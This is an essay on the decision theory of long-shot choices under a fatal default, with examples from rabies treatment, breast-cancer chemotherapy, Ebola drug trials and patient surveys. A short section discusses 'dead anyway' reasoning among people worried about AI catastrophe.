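Suffering before death counts in full. If an operation causes a month of pain, the patient goes through that month whether or not the operation saves him. Anything else he gives up while alive also counts in full, but the size of the loss depends on how long he would have had it. A man who sells his house today loses 20 years of living in it if he expects to die in 20 years, but only 30 days if he expects to die in 30 days.

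Most alternatives have costs of both kinds. If *s* is the part that matters only to survivors and *e* is the part that counts in every outcome, the alternative is worth *a*(1 − *s*) − *e*, and the bar becomes

*a* > (*d* + *e*)/(1 − *s*)

For the patient with a default of 0.05, suppose that losing the house has an *s* of 0.30, which counts only if he lives, and the pain has an *e* of 0.02. The bar is then 0.07/0.70, or 0.10. If the pain is ten times as bad, the bar rises to about 0.36.

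The burden on other people doesn't shrink either. The surgeon's time, the hospital bed and any debts the patient leaves to his relatives matter just as much if he dies, because the people affected are still alive.

Finally, the patient may pay for an operation he didn't need. If he is one of the 5 in 100 who would have survived without it, he would have kept both his life and his house by doing nothing. The bar *d*/(1 − *c*) allows for this because *d* includes patients like him, but people who say "we would be dead anyway" may forget that this is true only if the default is fatal. In the table above, raising *d* from 0.01 to 0.45 raises the bar from 0.02 to 0.90.

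### Heirs and insurance

So far we have assumed that the patient has no family. Most people care what happens to their money after they die, and some have families who will need it more then than they do now. For example, when a parent with a good salary and few savings dies, her salary stops, so each dollar she leaves may be worth more to her children than it was to the household while she was working.

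The table below applies the willingness-to-pay formula to three people. Each figure is what a person should pay for a small cut in risk, as a multiple of what they would pay if they were in almost no danger. Within each column, only the risk of death changes.

| Risk of death | A dollar is worth nothing after death | A fifth as much | Twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 in 100 | 2 | 1.7 | 0.67 |
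| 90 in 100 | 10 | 3.6 | 0.53 |
| 99 in 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 0.50 |

In the middle column the effect levels off, because even a small concern for heirs limits it. In the last column it reverses. Breyer and Felder call this reversal the *constrained-bequest effect*, because it arises when someone can't leave her heirs as much as she wants to. The reversal raises the bar. With *d* at 0.01 and *c* at 0.5, a cost that hurts twice as much if she dies puts the bar at 0.67, higher than if the cost counted equally in every outcome.

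If the parent can buy life insurance at a fair price, she will move money to her children until a dollar is worth the same to her whether she lives or dies. The dead-anyway effect, as Pratt and Zeckhauser defined it, then disappears. But a greater risk of death makes her insurance more expensive and leaves her poorer, so she may still pay less for survival when she is in more danger.

For someone without heirs, the relevant insurance is an annuity, which pays only while he is alive. Breyer and Felder (2002), in *The Dead-Anyway Effect Revis(it)ed*, treat it as a tontine, a pool of savings that the surviving members divide among themselves. Suppose 100 people each put in $10,000. If 50 survive, each gets $20,000, and if only 10 survive, each gets $100,000. The greater the danger, the richer the survivors will be and the less they will miss any one dollar. People in greater danger will therefore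 still pay more for a small cut in risk if they are averse to financial risk. They pay more because they will be rich if they live, whereas Pratt and Zeckhauser's patient pays more because he will probably die.

Evidence that people behave in any of these ways is thin. Breyer and Felder cite a 1987 survey by Kerry Smith and William Desvousges in which most comparisons went the other way, with people offering more when their initial risk was smaller. In a large panel study, Breyer and Markus Grabka found no significant link between signs of risk, such as age or a recent hospital stay, and the value people put on money. Breyer and Felder suggest that state pensions could be part of the explanation, because they are wealth that people can't pass on. So the dead-anyway effect is better established as a conclusion about what a person with certain preferences should do than as a description of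 what people do.

### Spending other people's money

A dying man who empties his bank account is spending money he will probably never use, but a government that pays for his treatment is spending money that belongs mostly to people who will live. Pratt and Zeckhauser therefore want to remove the dead-anyway effect from public decisions. They ask what spending rule people would agree to before they knew how rich they would be or what risks they would face. If everybody will be equally rich, people should choose the rule that saves the most lives for the money. A government can derive this rule from willingness to pay by multiplying each person's figure by the expected value of a dollar to that person. This cancels the denominator and leaves *u*(*w*) − *v*(*w*), the value of living instead of dying.

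Porat and Tabbach give an example of what goes wrong without the correction. A government can either cut one person's risk of death from 90% to 70%, or cut the risks of two others from 30% to 10% each. The second option saves twice as many lives on average. But if each of the three has $2 million and values life itself, apart from what money can buy, at $1 million, the first person would pay $2 million and the other two only about $1.33 million between them. A government that based its decision on these amounts would choose the first option, which saves fewer lives.

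Doctors and insurers face a similar problem. In *The Value of Life Near its End and Terminal Care*, Becker, Murphy and Philipson give the low opportunity cost of money near death as one reason why heavy spending on terminal care can be rational. They add that some of their conclusions change for somebody buying insurance in advance, who still has other uses for the premium.

Porat and Tabbach go further than Pratt and Zeckhauser, arguing that even patients who pay their own bills spend too much. They imagine a man with $4 million, no family and a 40% chance of survival, which an operation would raise to 50%. If he values life itself at $1 million, he should be willing to pay up to $1 million for the operation. Yet the operation is worth only $100,000 to society, leaving aside what his friends would lose, because it adds 10 percentage points to the chance of saving a life valued at $1 million.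 Part of the difference is the dead-anyway discount. The rest arises because he is also paying for a better chance to enjoy his fortune himself, when somebody else could enjoy it if he died.

He would do better to sell his estate in advance. An insurer that inherits his $4 million if he dies could afford to pay him $6 million if he lives, because a 60% chance of receiving $4 million and a 40% chance of paying $6 million both average $2.4 million. If the insurer also adjusts that payment to what he spends on treatment, he has a reason to protect his estate and will pay no more than $100,000 for the operation. Porat and Tabbach admit that such contracts are hard to write, because the insurer would have to monitor his spending. They oppose state limits on what patients may spend on themselves, partly because patients could spend the money on something else.

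They also reject Pratt and Zeckhauser's view that reducing the risk to a wealthy person's life is worth more because wealth makes life more enjoyable. Their reply is persuasive for money, which somebody else can spend, but less so for possessions that only the owner values. They concede this, giving wedding rings as an example.

### When everyone would die together

These objections to the dead-anyway effect all assume that somebody survives to use the money, which is not true of a catastrophe that kills everyone. Compare a disease that will kill 90 people in every 100 with an asteroid that has a 90 in 100 chance of killing everybody. Each person's risk is the same. But if the asteroid hits, nobody is left to inherit anything, while the survivors of the disease inherit what the dead leave behind and will get less if money was spent on a failed cure.

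Pratt and Zeckhauser's correction makes no difference in the asteroid case, because the taxpayers are in as much danger as the people they are paying to save. Insurance also can't move wealth from the outcome in which people die to the one in which they live. An insurer that could collect only after the impact would have no one left to collect from. In a tontine, either everyone would die and no one would be left to receive the shares, or everyone would live and there would be no dead members' shares to divide. A society threatened with extinction therefore has a stronger case for using the lower bar than a single patient does. If its default chance of survival is 0.05, it should accept an alternative that costs half the value of surviving as long as the chance of success is above 0.10.

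That figure is right only if the whole cost comes after the catastrophe, and for a society much of it usually comes earlier. People who build an asteroid defence for 20 years have to live on less during that time, whether or not it works. If half the cost comes before the impact date, *s* and *e* are both 0.25 and the bar is 0.30/0.75, or 0.40. If the whole cost comes before that date, the bar is 0.55.

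The lower bar is also wrong for a disaster that leaves survivors. They may need food, medicine and machinery far more than people do now, just as the parent's children need her savings more once her salary has stopped. A government that sells its grain reserve to pay for a scheme to prevent a famine should give the loss of the grain more weight, because if the scheme fails, people will be starving and will need that grain.

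## When a failed attempt is worse than doing nothing

People who expect to die often say that they have nothing to lose. A doctor might say it of the patient with the failing heart. He is dying, so he should try anything that might help, whatever the odds. This is a dominance argument with three premises:

1. No possible result of the attempt is worse than the default.
2. The attempt does not use up a better chance of survival.
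3. The attempt harms nobody else.

If all three are true, the chance is worth taking whether it is one in three or one in a million. But a dying patient can still have weeks to live, as Barnard's first patients did, or an ordinary treatment that sometimes works, and a failed attempt can take these away.

If the attempt can turn out worse than the default, *h* is above zero. If the attempt uses up a better chance, it has to beat that chance, not just the default. Harm to other people is not part of the patient's utilities, and it raises the separate question of whether those people agreed to it.

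### How extra harm raises the bar

As before, a successful attempt is worth 1 − *c* and a failed one −*c* − *h*. The expected utility of the attempt is therefore

*a*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *a*)(−*c* − *h*) = *a*(1 + *h*) − *c* − *h*

This is greater than *d* when

*a* > (*d* + *c* + *h*)/(1 + *h*)

For a patient with a default of 0.01 and a cost of 0.02, the bar is 0.03 if failure does no extra harm. If *h* is 0.5, meaning failure is worse than the default by half the value of survival, the bar rises to 0.53/1.5, or about 0.35. A treatment with a 0.1 chance of success is easily worth choosing in the first case but a serious mistake in the second.

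| *h*, with *c* at 0.02 | Bar if *d* is 0.01 | Bar if *d* is 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.88 |

When failure adds harm, the chance of success that a treatment needs rises much more for the patient whose default is worse. If failure added no harm, he would accept even a treatment that nearly always fails. With such a treatment, he would nearly always suffer any harm that failure did add. The people most inclined to say they have nothing to lose should therefore look hardest at what happens if the attempt fails.

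The formula also limits how much caution extra harm can justify. An attempt is worthwhile if its chance of failure is at most (1 − *d* − *c*)/(1 + *h*). Compared with an *h* of 0, an *h* of 1 halves this limit and an *h* of 3 cuts it to a quarter. Bringing back the guarantee standard therefore takes an enormous *h*, like the 30 calculated earlier for the heart patient.

Extra harm can also mean survival in a condition the patient considers worse than death, which counts as a failure with a negative value. Suppose that one failed attempt in ten leaves him in a state as far below death as good health is above it, and that the other nine end as the default would have. Averaged over all the failures, *h* is 0.10, which raises the chance of success he needs from 3 in 100 to about 12 in 100.

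### Rabies and the Milwaukee protocol

Once symptoms appear, rabies kills more than 99.9% of patients, according to *Lyssaviruses and rabies*, so the default is almost certain death. In 2004 doctors in Milwaukee treated Jeanna Giese, an unvaccinated 15-year-old who had caught the disease from a bat. They put her in a coma with ketamine and midazolam and gave her the antivirals amantadine and ribavirin, hoping to protect her brain until her immune system could clear the virus. She survived with limited lasting problems and is now a mother of three, according to Worms & Germs Blog's *Rabies treatment demise of the Milwaukee protocol* (2026).

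Doctors elsewhere copied the treatment, which became known as the Milwaukee protocol, and their patients kept dying. By August 2015, the neurologist Alan Jackson and his colleague Frederick Zeiler had counted 31 failures. They found little scientific support for the coma or the drugs, and urged doctors to reconsider seriously before using the protocol again. They thought Giese probably survived because of good intensive care and her own resistance, since she already had antibodies to the virus when she reached hospital. *Human Rabies Treatment* (Lacy, Phasuk and Scholand, 2024) reports at least 53 failures. By 2025 Jackson had counted at least 64, and he called for doctors to abandon the protocol.

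Rodney Willoughby, who treated Giese, disagrees. His undated conference abstract, *Treatment of Human Rabies*, claims 11 survivors with the protocol and at least six with other approaches. The Medical College of Wisconsin's *Rabies Registry* compares the first 115 attempts with published cases from rich countries and reports that patients on the protocol survived significantly longer. But doctors can postpone a death for weeks without preventing it. Lacy and colleagues describe earlier patients in India who lived longer than usual with good intensive care, but all died.

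Published cases are an unreliable guide to how well the drugs work. Ledesma, Lemos and Horta (2020), in *Comparing clinical protocols for the treatment of human rabies*, collected 39 cases, with 11 survivors. According to their table, five of the 23 patients who received both amantadine and ketamine survived, as did five of the six who received neither drug. This difference is more likely to arise because doctors write up remarkable recoveries and seldom write up ordinary deaths than because the drugs are deadly. Ledesma and colleagues say that many rabies deaths go unpublished, even when doctors used the protocol.

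Jackson's count does not prove that the protocol is useless either. Suppose that Giese is the only real success in 65 attempts. If the true chance of success were 10 in 100, the probability of seeing one success or none would be below 1 in 100. If the true chance were 5 in 100, that probability would be about 16 in 100. The record is therefore consistent with a chance of about 5 in 100, which is many times better than the default and would be enough if *c* were 0.02 and *h* were zero.

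A patient's decision depends heavily on what he loses if the protocol fails. The usual treatment for rabies is palliative care: a quiet room, drugs for pain and agitation, and relatives at the bedside if they comfort him. Lacy and colleagues cite a programme in the Philippines where all 22 patients given the sedative haloperidol became considerably less agitated and anxious. Under the protocol, a patient in a coma gives up his last conversations. Zeiler and Jackson add that deep sedation increases the risk of infection and makes patients dependent on drugs to keep up their blood pressure.

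Solving the formula for *h* shows that a patient should accept at most (*a* − *c* − *d*)/(1 − *a*) of extra harm. With *a* at 0.05, *c* at 0.02 and *d* at 0.001, that is about 0.03. If he values a calmer death more than a 3 in 100 chance of survival, he should refuse the protocol, even though it would multiply his chance of survival by 50.

Survival may also be worth less than he expects. Of the 11 survivors in the table in Ledesma et al., five had few lasting problems, two had moderate ones and four had severe ones. Suppose he values these outcomes at 1, 0.5 and −0.5. Survival is then worth about 0.36 on average, and a 5 in 100 chance of it is worth only 0.018. That is less than the 0.02 he gives up by trying the protocol, even before he counts any extra harm from failure. Another patient might think life with severe brain damage far better than death, and could reasonably choose the protocol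 on the same evidence. Such damage is a risk of keeping anyone with rabies alive, and the drugs don't seem to cause it, since the table lists all four of the worst affected survivors as having received neither amantadine nor ketamine.

Some patients have better odds than others. Lacy and colleagues think aggressive treatment may be reasonable for someone who is young, has had some vaccine, makes antibodies early or caught the virus from an American bat. They want doctors to warn the family first that the patient may survive with severe damage.

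The protocol could also deprive patients of a better chance, though this applies more to future patients than to the one being treated. Worms & Germs Blog argues that if doctors believe they already have a treatment that might work, they have less reason to develop another. It quotes Willoughby's reply to his critics: "We do not change a successful protocol even if mechanistically mysterious." The protocol has in fact changed a good deal. It no longer includes ribavirin, and the Medical College of Wisconsin's *Milwaukee Protocol, version 7.1 B*, written for vaccinated patients infected by dogs, advises against burst suppression, which Giese's doctors used. Burst suppression is a coma so deep that the brain's electrical activity nearly stops for seconds at a time.

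### High-dose chemotherapy for breast cancer

Women with breast cancer usually had more to lose than patients with rabies, because ordinary treatment gave many of them years of life. In the late 1980s and the 1990s, when a woman's cancer had spread or was likely to return, many American oncologists offered chemotherapy in doses high enough to destroy her bone marrow. They then restored it with marrow or stem cells collected from her beforehand. Ordinary doses killed some of the cancer, so the oncologists expected much larger doses to kill more.

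The idea was plausible, and some patients sued insurers that refused to pay. Trials recruited slowly, because women who could get the transplant outside a trial had little reason to risk being randomly assigned to go without it. *False Hope*, a history of the treatment by Richard Rettig and colleagues, says that more than 30,000 women had undergone it by the time published trials showed that it did not work.

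Edward Stadtmauer and colleagues published one of those trials in 2000. In it, 199 women whose cancer had spread and had responded to initial chemotherapy received either a transplant or continued treatment at ordinary doses. Three years later, 32% of the transplant group and 38% of the other group were alive, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The most encouraging results had come from Werner Bezwoda, a South African oncologist who admitted in 2000 that he had misrepresented his work.

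A larger American trial, which William Peters and colleagues reported in 2005, shows that a treatment can work against a disease without improving overall survival. The 785 women in it had cancer in at least ten lymph nodes. Fewer of those who had the transplant relapsed, but the treatment killed 33 of them, while the lower dose given to the other group killed nobody. Five years later, 71% of each group were alive. The transplant presumably killed some women who would have lived without it, which is the outcome in the bottom right-hand cell of the table for the heart patient.

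### Four drugs for Ebola

An Ebola outbreak that began in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 killed about two-thirds of the people known to have caught the disease. Doctors had four experimental treatments. Three were antibodies that attach to the virus and block it (ZMapp, REGN-EB3 and mAb114), and the fourth was the antiviral drug remdesivir. At first doctors used all four under emergency rules, without a control group. Patients had good reason to accept any of them, but nobody knew which was best.

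The PALM trial began that November. As *The Evolution of Medical Countermeasures for Ebola Virus Disease* describes, researchers randomly assigned equal proportions of patients to the four drugs and used ZMapp as the control because it had been tested in an earlier trial. In August 2019, after 681 of a planned 725 people had enrolled, the trial's safety board reviewed the results and recommended that all new patients receive one of the two drugs that were clearly doing better. *Insights on Current FDA-Approved Monoclonal Antibodies Against Ebola Virus Infection* gives the share of patients who died within 28 days, and *The development of broad-spectrum antiviral medical countermeasures to treat viral hemorrhagic fevers* breaks down survival by how much virus patients had in their blood.

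| Drug | Died within 28 days | Survived, less virus in the blood | Survived, more virus in the blood |
|---|---|---|---|
| REGN-EB3 | 34% | 91% | 36% |
| mAb114 | 35% | 89% | 31% |
| ZMapp | 50% | 75% | 15% |
| Remdesivir | 53% | 69% | 14% |

A patient who took the first drug on offer because he thought he had nothing to lose could have ended up with remdesivir instead of REGN-EB3, which would have lowered his chance of survival by 19 percentage points. The choice of drug mattered greatly even for the sickest patients, whose default was so bad that almost any drug could look worth trying. They were more than twice as likely to survive on either of the two better drugs as on either of the other two.

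Every group in PALM received a drug, so the trial cannot show how much any of the four drugs improved on ordinary care. Comparing its death rates with the outbreak's overall rate of two-thirds would be misleading, because the overall rate includes people who died without reaching a treatment centre. *Effects of therapies for Ebola virus disease*, a review that combines direct and indirect comparisons between trials, concludes that REGN-EB3 and mAb114 reduce deaths compared with ordinary care. It finds the evidence on ZMapp very uncertain. The patients who accepted ZMapp may have gained a little or nothing.

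### Should doctors randomise patients who will probably die?

Many doctors and patients dislike leaving a dying person's treatment to chance. Lacy and colleagues consider placebo-controlled trials impossible for a disease as deadly as rabies, and note that people could see assignment to the placebo group as a "death sentence". They also doubt that consent means much when death is certain without treatment and almost certain with it. Patients and families in that position will agree to nearly anything. Similar disputes arose over HIV in the early 1980s and Ebola in 2014.

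Giving a dying patient a placebo denies them a lifesaving treatment only if the drug works, and researchers run the trial because they do not know whether it does. In the breast-cancer trials, the women who did not get the transplant did no worse than those who did. The objection to placebos has more force when the early evidence for a drug is very strong. If nine of the first ten patients recovered from a disease that usually kills nine in ten, a doctor who gave the eleventh a placebo would be sacrificing that patient to convince other doctors.

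The PALM researchers avoided most of this difficulty by giving every patient a drug. Doctors were already using all four drugs, so random assignment reduced a patient's chance of survival only if his doctor would have chosen better than chance, and before the trial no doctor had good grounds for choosing. About 175 people died in the groups given the two less effective drugs, some 60 more than would have died on the better ones. Without the trial, doctors might have unknowingly kept losing patients at that rate. The safety board checked the results before the trial was due to end, so later patients benefited sooner.

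Willoughby also supports randomised trials for rabies. He argues that there is enough *equipoise*, or uncertainty about whether conventional critical care or experimental treatment is better, to justify them. Everyone in such a trial could have intensive care, which removes much of the objection to a placebo. The harder problem is finding enough patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in survival from 1 in 100 to 5 in 100, researchers would need about 280 patients in each group. The total would be nearly five times the 115 attempts in the registry's comparison. Willoughby wants a multinational review board to speed up the work, and such a trial could hardly happen without hospitals in several countries.

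### "We are all dead anyway"

Some people who expect AI to destroy humanity reason like a patient who will try anything. When critics say their plan to prevent the catastrophe almost certainly won't work, they reply that if the critics are right, everyone will die anyway, so they may as well act as if the critics are wrong.

Yudkowsky rejected this argument in April 2022, in a post where he also declared humanity almost certain to fail at *alignment*, getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. One of his reasons was that people rarely make only one convenient assumption. Each time they meet an unwelcome claim, they say that they are doomed if it is true and so might as well assume it is false. If three independent assumptions each have a 1 in 10 chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is 1 in 1,000. Someone whose plan depends on all three may not notice how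 unlikely that is, because he never multiplies the probabilities.

He also expects that if humanity survives, it will probably be because something goes better than expected in a way nobody predicted. People can take advantage of this only if they still have resources and an accurate view of their situation, and desperate schemes leave them with less of both. He adds that such schemes usually do active harm, because the people who invent them tend to dismiss objections by saying that everyone is doomed anyway.

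This is an attack on the premise that the attempt does not use up a better chance, and a short calculation shows when it succeeds. Let *q* be the chance that the scheme works, and let *k* be the share of humanity's other chances that it destroys if it fails. With the scheme, the chance of survival is

*a* = *q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *k*)*d*

Leaving other costs aside, this is better than the default when

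*q* > *kd*/(1 − (1 − *k*)*d*)

If *d* is 0.05 and a failed scheme would destroy every other chance, *q* must be above 0.05. If it would destroy a tenth of them, *q* must be above about 0.005. The man with the scheme is right if a failure would destroy none of them, because any *q* above zero is then enough.

Small amounts of damage add up when many people reason this way. Suppose 20 groups each try a scheme with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, and each failure destroys a tenth of whatever other chances remain. Together they reduce humanity's chance of survival from 5% to about 2.6%, even though each group could truthfully say that its scheme might have saved the world. The groups can't discount this damage like financial costs that matter only to survivors, because it makes survival less likely.

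Yudkowsky also says that a plan in an untested field that looks 40% likely to work has no chance in practice, which is harder to accept. Plans do tend to turn out worse than they look, but he offers no record of past plans to support a discount that large. Taken literally, his claim would also rule out most attempts to solve the problem, including attempts he is glad people made. He defends his own institute's unsuccessful research on alignment, because nobody could know that the problem was too hard until somebody had seriously tried. He only opposes relying on a long shot while pretending that it will probably work. A plan can be worth investigating at much lower odds than would justify relying on it.

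In place of false hope, he proposes that people "die with dignity", which he defines as raising the *log odds* of survival. The odds are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of dying, and each doubling counts as one unit. Raising the chance of survival from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 therefore counts about as much as raising it from 1 in 3 to 1 in 2. This may help people keep working when each contribution looks negligible. Ten doublings would take humanity's chance of survival from 1 in 1,000 to slightly better than even.

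But the scale can mislead as a measure of value. One project is certain to double a 1 in 1,000 chance of survival. Another has a 1 in 10 chance of raising it to 1 in 2 and otherwise does nothing. Both add about one unit on average, but the second gives humanity roughly a 5 in 100 chance of surviving and the first only 2 in 1,000. Comparing them correctly requires calculating the overall chance of survival under each project before converting it to log odds.

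Jeffrey Ladish (2022), in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepted the strategy but found the slogan demoralising. His alternative comes from the card game Magic: The Gathering, where an *out* is a card that could still win a game the player is losing. Suppose a player will lose next turn unless she draws one of three cards from the 40 left in her deck. She should play as if she will draw one of them, because she loses whatever she does if she draws one of the other 37. This is the "nothing to lose" argument again, and it is valid here because she knows what is in her deck.

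Readers objected that nobody knows humanity's outs. Someone who plays for the outs he can think of may ruin others without noticing. In the calculation above, he has omitted the unknown outs from *d* and set *k* to zero, so his scheme seems to need only the slightest chance of success. One reader added that doing enormous damage is much easier than solving the problem, so a few people who decide that dangerous measures are necessary could outweigh many who make sensible plans.

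Ladish had anticipated part of this. He told readers not to bet on one unlikely scheme and said the slogan is not permission to carry out crazy or violent plans. He called the worry about dangerous people legitimate, but said those drawn to destructive plans tend to execute them badly, citing Aum Shinrikyo. That is limited reassurance, because the cult still killed more than a dozen people when it released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

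He was more convincing about what to do when there is no known out. He admitted that he knew of none, and proposed searching for them while working on things that any successful plan would probably need, even if the rest of the plan is unlikely to be achieved. For example, a reliable way to tell whether an AI is deceiving its makers would help every plan that depends on such a test. If the work fails, it will have used some money and several researchers' time, but other plans will be about where they were.

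## How small a chance is worth taking

If a patient has a 1% chance of surviving without treatment, and he considers the burdens of treatment as bad as a 2-percentage-point drop in his chance of survival, he should accept any treatment that has a better than 3% chance of saving him. This assumes that he maximises expected utility and that a failed attempt does no extra harm. That sounds like a desperate gamble to many healthy people, but many cancer patients say they would accept worse odds.

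### The chances that patients accept

In *Attitudes to chemotherapy* (1990), Slevin, Stubbs and colleagues asked people how much good a course of chemotherapy would have to do before they would agree to it. They questioned 100 patients with newly diagnosed solid tumours who had been referred to a London teaching hospital to be considered for chemotherapy. For comparison, 100 matched controls without cancer, 148 cancer doctors, 790 general practitioners and 303 cancer nurses answered the same questionnaire.

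All respondents considered two imaginary treatments, one with severe side effects and one with mild ones. They gave the smallest benefit that would make each treatment worthwhile, answering separately for a chance of cure, extra months of life and a chance of relief from symptoms. The median answers for the severe treatment differed widely.

| Smallest acceptable benefit | Patients | People without cancer | Doctors and nurses |
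|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of cure | 1% | 50% | 10–50% |
| Extra life | 12 months | 24–60 months | 12–24 months |
| Chance of relief from symptoms | 10% | 75% | 50–75% |

If we assume that nobody expected a cure without treatment, *d* is zero and the smallest chance of a cure each person would accept is *c*. On that assumption, the median patient thought the treatment at most a hundredth as bad as dying, while the median person without cancer thought it half as bad. This gap seems more likely to come from healthy people's difficulty imagining a fatal default than from such a large disagreement about nausea and hair loss, though the study did not test this. Healthy people compare months of sickness with the life they have now, rather than with an expected death as the patients do.

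The patients' figure may be too high, because 1% was the lowest chance of cure on the questionnaire and some patients might have accepted less. For the severe treatment, 53% of patients chose 1%, compared with 19% of the people without cancer. Fifty patients answered again three months after starting treatment, and their answers had not changed significantly. So they do not seem to have accepted such small chances only because they underestimated the side effects.

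The study has some weaknesses. People who had already decided against chemotherapy were unlikely to be on that ward, so the patients were probably keener on treatment than cancer patients in general. Only 30% of the nurses and 37% of the radiotherapists replied. The treatments were also imaginary.

Later researchers got more mixed results. *Cancer patients, doctors and nurses vary in their willingness to undertake cancer chemotherapy* (1995) describes a similar survey of 98 patients and 223 other people. The patients as a whole were among the most reluctant to accept a toxic treatment. Age explains part of the difference. Patients under 50 were more willing than healthy people and professionals of similar age, and the median patient under 40 would have accepted the treatment for a 7% chance of cure.

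Silvestri, Pritchard and Welch (1998), in *Preferences for chemotherapy in patients with advanced non-small cell lung cancer*, asked about extra time instead of a cure. They interviewed 81 people who had already had chemotherapy for advanced lung cancer and described to them a patient with about four months to live. The median person wanted at least 4.5 more months to accept mild side effects and 9 more to accept severe ones. Chemotherapy added about 3 months, and only 22% would have chosen it for that. Answers varied widely. One man would have accepted it for a single extra week, in case somebody discovered a cure in that time. A woman would have refused it for two more years, because she had lived a full life and did not want treatment to spoil the time she had left.

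Silvestri and colleagues point out that a small average gain can include a large benefit to a few people. An average gain of three months might mean that every patient gains three months, or that one in 20 gains five years and the rest gain nothing. People might well refuse the first and accept the second. That would help to explain why patients in this study wanted so much extra time before they would accept treatment, while those in Slevin's would accept it for so small a chance of cure.

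People may not do what they say they would do in a hypothetical case, so Koedoot, de Haan and colleagues (2003), in *Palliative chemotherapy or best supportive care*, followed 140 Dutch patients with metastatic cancer as they made a real treatment decision. Before seeing the oncologist, 68% of those who expected an offer of chemotherapy preferred it to watchful waiting. Eventually 78% of patients chose it, including nearly everyone who had preferred it beforehand, so stated preferences predicted choices fairly well. The choices may still have been poorly informed. Doctors give this kind of chemotherapy mainly to relieve or postpone symptoms, yet the patients who wanted it most were those who cared most about living longer. Rabow (2014), in *Chemotherapy near the end of life*, cites evidence that most patients with metastatic cancer do not clearly understand the purpose of such treatment.

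These studies show that many people will accept a 1 in 100 chance when the default is bad enough, but that people in the same position can require very different minimum chances. Some of this variation comes from different views of *c*, and some may come from different attitudes to risk, which expected utility leaves out unless they affect the utilities themselves.

### Giving long shots less weight

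A person who maximises expected utility counts a 1 in 100 chance of survival as a hundredth as good as certain survival. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of *risk-weighted expected utility* allows it to count for less. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) calls her theory the best-defended alternative to the usual account of risk aversion.

If an option has a better outcome with probability *p* and a worse one otherwise, its risk-weighted value is

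worse + *r*(*p*) × (better − worse)

The *risk function*, *r*, describes the person's attitude to risk. It rises from 0 when *p* is 0 to 1 when *p* is 1. If *r*(*p*) is *p*, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. For someone who dislikes risk, *r*(*p*) is smaller than *p*. One simple choice is *r*(*p*) = *p*², which gives an even chance of the better outcome a weight of a quarter and a 1 in 10 chance a weight of a hundredth.

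To find the bar, assume again that the patient pays the cost whatever happens and that failure does no extra harm. The alternative gives him 1 − *c* if it works and −*c* if it fails, so the difference between the two outcomes is 1 and the alternative is worth *r*(*a*) − *c*. The default is worth *r*(*d*). He should choose the alternative when *r*(*a*) is greater than *r*(*d*) + *c*. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², this means

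*a* > √(*d*² + *c*)

For a patient with *d* at 0.01 and *c* at 0.02, the bar is the square root of 0.0201, or about 0.14, instead of 0.03. He would turn down a treatment with a 0.10 chance of saving him, even though it would make him ten times as likely to live.

| *d*, with *c* at 0.02 | Bar with expected utility | Bar with *r*(*p*) = *p*² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
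| 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.14 |

In the table, aversion to risk leaves the bar about where it was for people whose default is fairly safe and raises it several-fold for the person whose default is worst. One might expect the opposite, that it would make people cautious when they have a lot to lose and bold when they have little. The bar rises most for the worst default because a risk-averse person values a percentage point of survival much less near the bottom of the scale than near the top. Going from a 1% to a 2% chance of survival adds 0.0003 to the risk-weighted value and going from 95% to 96% adds 0.019, while the cost is 0.02 in both cases.

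Risk aversion therefore raises the bar only if the patient loses something when the alternative fails, such as a month without pain. If *c* is zero, *r*(*a*) is greater than *r*(*d*) whenever *a* is greater than *d*, so even the most risk-averse patient should accept any improvement. If the loss matters only to survivors, risk aversion lowers the bar. A patient with a default of 0.01 who would have to sell a house worth half the value of survival needs a 2 in 100 chance if he maximises expected utility, but only about 1.4 in 100 if *r*(*p*) is *p*². He is exchanging a smaller chance of a better life for a larger chance of a poorer one, which a cautious person should like.

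The patients in Slevin's study who accepted a 1 in 100 chance of cure cannot have been this averse to risk, unless they thought the treatment would be almost no burden. If *d* is zero and *r*(*p*) = *p*², accepting that chance requires *c* to be less than 1 in 10,000.

### The patient who changes his mind

The main objection to risk-weighted expected utility is that it can lead a person to make a plan and then want to break it, even though he has learned nothing he didn't expect. Consider a man who will certainly die without a transplant. There is a 1 in 10 chance that a suitable organ will become available. If one does, the operation has a 30 in 100 chance of saving him. Suppose *c* is 0.02 and *r*(*p*) is *p*².

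Suppose that an organ arrives. The operation is then worth 0.30² − 0.02 = 0.07 and refusing it is worth 0, so he accepts.

Now suppose that he has to decide today whether to join the waiting list. If he joins, there are three possible outcomes. He has a 3 in 100 chance of surviving, worth 0.98. He has a 90 in 100 chance of dying without an operation, worth 0, and a 7 in 100 chance of dying after one, worth −0.02. With three outcomes, the theory starts from the worst and adds each improvement, multiplied by *r* of the chance of doing at least that well:

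−0.02 + 0.93² × 0.02 + 0.03² × 0.98 = −0.002

This is less than 0, so he should refuse to join the list, even though he knows he would want the operation if an organ became available. Someone who maximises expected utility doesn't have this problem, because joining the list is worth 0.028 to him, a tenth of what the operation will be worth if an organ arrives.

The man breaks a rule that decision theorists call the *sure-thing principle*. If two options have the same result unless some event happens, the choice between them should depend only on their results if it does. Joining the list and refusing to join have the same result if no organ arrives, so he should consider only what he would want if one did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) cites a 1988 proof by Peter Hammond that anyone who does not maximise expected utility must either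 be inconsistent over time or care about something besides the consequences of their choices.

Defenders of rival theories can either deny that a sensible person with such preferences gets into this trouble, or accept the inconsistency and argue that it isn't irrational. To avoid the inconsistency, the man could decide on a whole plan today and stick to it. But he would then have to refuse an organ he wants when it is offered, because of a risk he has already survived.

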